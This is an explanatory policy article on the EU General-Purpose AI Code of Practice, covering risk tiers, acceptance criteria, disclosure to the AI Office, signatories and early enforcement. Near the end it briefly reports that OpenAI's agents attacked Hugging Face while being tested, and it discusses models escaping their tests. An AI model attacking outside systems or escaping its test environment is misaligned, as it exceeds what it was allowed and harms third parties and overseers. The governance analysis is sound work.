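1. Measurable tiers. For each of the four named risks, the company defines levels in terms of what a model can do. It can add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
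2. Acceptance criteria. The company describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and all the risks together, are acceptable.
3. A justification. It explains why using the tiers in this way ensures that the risks are acceptable.
4. A safety margin. It allows for abilities that improve after testing, tests that underestimate the model, and safeguards that people find ways around.
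5. A consequence. It continues to develop, sell or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The company also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. Anthropic made a similar promise, to define the next safety level before it was needed, but withdrew that promise in March 2025.

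### An invented example

Suppose a company is worried that its model could break into other companies' computer networks. It might write the following.

1. Tier: the model can break into at least 25% of well-defended corporate networks without human help.
2. Test: the company builds 40 realistic copies of such networks, and the model attacks each one once.
3. Safety margin: 25% of 40 is 10, but the company treats the tier as reached if the model breaks into 6. A model with a true success rate of 25% would have only about a 4% chance of managing five or fewer through bad luck. The margin also allows for customers who get more out of the model than the company's testers did.
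4. Criterion: a model at this tier is acceptable only if outside testers get past its safeguards in no more than 5 of 500 attempts.
5. Justification: the company closes an account after a few suspicious requests, so it expects that an attacker would rarely get as far as a successful one.
6. Consequence: if the testers succeed 20 times, the company doesn't release the model to the public. It could offer the model to vetted security firms if that made the risk acceptable, or improve the safeguards and test again.

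A security expert could object that 25% is far too high, that the copies are harder to attack than real networks, or that attackers can easily open new accounts. Another signatory could choose 75% for the tier and 50 successes for the criterion, as long as it could justify them. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, would have some grounds to object, because the code requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art" and a competitor's limits would be much stricter.

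Neither company would have to say how many successful attacks a year it would tolerate. The code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they can use words such as "moderate". The justification is therefore the only place where a company has to connect its test results to the harm people might suffer, and a vague one would leave the AI Office with little to check.

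### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Signatories have to tell the AI Office much more than they tell the public.

| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text, within five business days of the company confirming it | A summary, if and as far as it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Report on each model | The full report, normally by the time the model goes on the market | A summary on the same condition, with high-level results and safeguards |
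| Test evidence | All relevant results, and at least five random samples from each relevant test | No samples required |
| What the company may remove | From the model report, only what national security laws require | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

The code doesn't require the public summary of a framework to include the tiers or the acceptance criteria. A company could publish several pages about its processes without revealing the figures of 25% and 5 in 500. California's law requires large developers to publish the framework itself, so a company covered by both may tell Europeans more than the code requires.

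Outsiders may learn little about a developer that signs the code. The French company Mistral AI signed it, yet the Future of Life Institute found in its 2026 index that Mistral still had no full safety framework. Mistral may have given the AI Office an unpublished framework, or it may have no model that the duties cover.

The AI Office may not get this extra information before the model is released. Under the code, the company can deliver its report on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model, so the AI Office could find a serious mistake in the justification when people are already using the model.

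### Information that could help attackers

Companies have good reason to tell a regulator some things they don't tell the public. In the invented example, the full report on a released model could describe up to five requests that got past the safeguards. Anyone could try those requests if they were published, and publishing the test networks would let the developer or a rival train a model to pass the tests.

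Publishing the criterion itself is much less dangerous. An attacker who learns that testers may succeed in at most 5 of 500 attempts still doesn't know which attempts worked. Knowing how many deaths a developer regards as catastrophic wouldn't help an attacker either.

Some information could help both the public and attackers. A company that publishes a tier for attacks on corporate networks, but none for attacks on power stations, reveals a gap in its testing. Signatories also have to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. One standard in the code covers roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. If a company announced that it could stop these attackers but nobody stronger, a foreign intelligence service would learn that it had a good chance of stealing the model. But that service would probably try anyway, and the company's neighbours,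 customers and government have an interest in knowing the limits of its security.

Companies could therefore publish the outcome they are trying to prevent, the tiers, the pass marks and the consequences, and give the test questions and known weaknesses only to the regulator. Aviation already works roughly like this. The limit of one in a billion is public, but the manufacturer can keep its safety analysis confidential. The code's exception for commercial information is harder to defend, because a company could use it to hide an embarrassingly lax criterion even though publishing it wouldn't help an attacker.

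Confidential disclosure also depends on a regulator with enough staff and independence to use it. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* puts the AI Office at around 125 people. Agence Europe gives a total of 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety, while the code's chairs had asked for 100. With 5 to 15 developers to supervise, the office has about three to eight safety staff per developer. It also faces pressure from Washington. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine for Google under a different law.

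If the AI Office accepted a weak limit because it lacked time or courage, outsiders would not be able to tell. The Midas Project could complain about GPT-5.3-Codex, and Nathan Calvin could ask whether OpenAI's agents had reached Critical, only because the relevant wording was public.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to Outlook Business (2025), it supported the safety rules but considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful.

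Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list of signatories either.

A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, has to show in some other way that it complies. Meta therefore still has to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it hasn't promised to do so with measurable tiers. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines in return for signing.

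### Whether a company should choose its own criteria

In an analysis, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that developers decide how much risk is acceptable and that others may tolerate less. CSET sees fixing the criteria in advance as a safeguard, because a company then can't adjust them to suit a particular release.

A signatory can get around that safeguard by changing its framework, as long as it records how and why. The code only requires it to confirm the framework two weeks before the model goes on the market. In the example, a company whose model broke into 8 networks could raise the trigger from 6 to 10 and release the model two weeks later. The AI Office would receive the old and new versions and the company's reasons, so it could object, but the public might not see any of them.

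AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, argues more generally for risk tiers because defining an unacceptable level of risk "sharpens the debate" and forces people to decide how much they will accept. Under the code, company employees make that decision. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators had more legitimacy to set such limits, and Kasirzadeh wanted international groups of experts to do it.

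Outside checks could make up for some of this. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts and found that between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective. The code provides for outside evaluators but lets a company do without them if it shows that it meets certain conditions. Even a good evaluator can only establish whether the model met the company's criterion, so somebody else has to judge whether the criterion was strict enough.

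The drafters don't seem to have explained directly why they left this choice to companies. Their statement mentions "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. One constraint is probably that the code exists to help companies comply with the Act. The Act has no figure for acceptable risk, so the drafters may have lacked the authority to impose one. The code's introduction also describes finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge" and calls for leaving room for better ones.

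The code may also reflect the views of Markus Anderljung, one of its vice-chairs. He had co-written the proposal with Koessler that developers should decide mainly by capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still too unreliable. The code similarly requires tiers based on capabilities and lets developers add risk estimates to them.

These are good reasons to let companies choose and revise their tests. They are less convincing reasons to let a company choose how many people it may put in danger, because better testing methods won't determine how many is acceptable.

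### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

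The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists the safety topics as security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. In October, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

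The reported topics do not include whether a developer's acceptance criteria are strict enough. By early December, the AI Office did not appear to have publicly challenged any company's criteria, though it may have done so in private. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under the relevant article of the Act. Regnier has declined to describe what companies have told the Commission.

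The code would require developers to report the incidents behind the requests at a much lower severity than California does. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft or escape of its weights, even if nobody is hurt. They must also reconsider their frameworks after near misses that suggest a risk is no longer acceptable.

It is disputed whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. A Commission official told reporters that the Act applies once a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic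 e OpenAI*. Signatories have promised to stop developing a model if its risks are unacceptable. On either reading of the Act, the Commission might be unable to fine a company that broke this promise while the model stayed in the laboratory.
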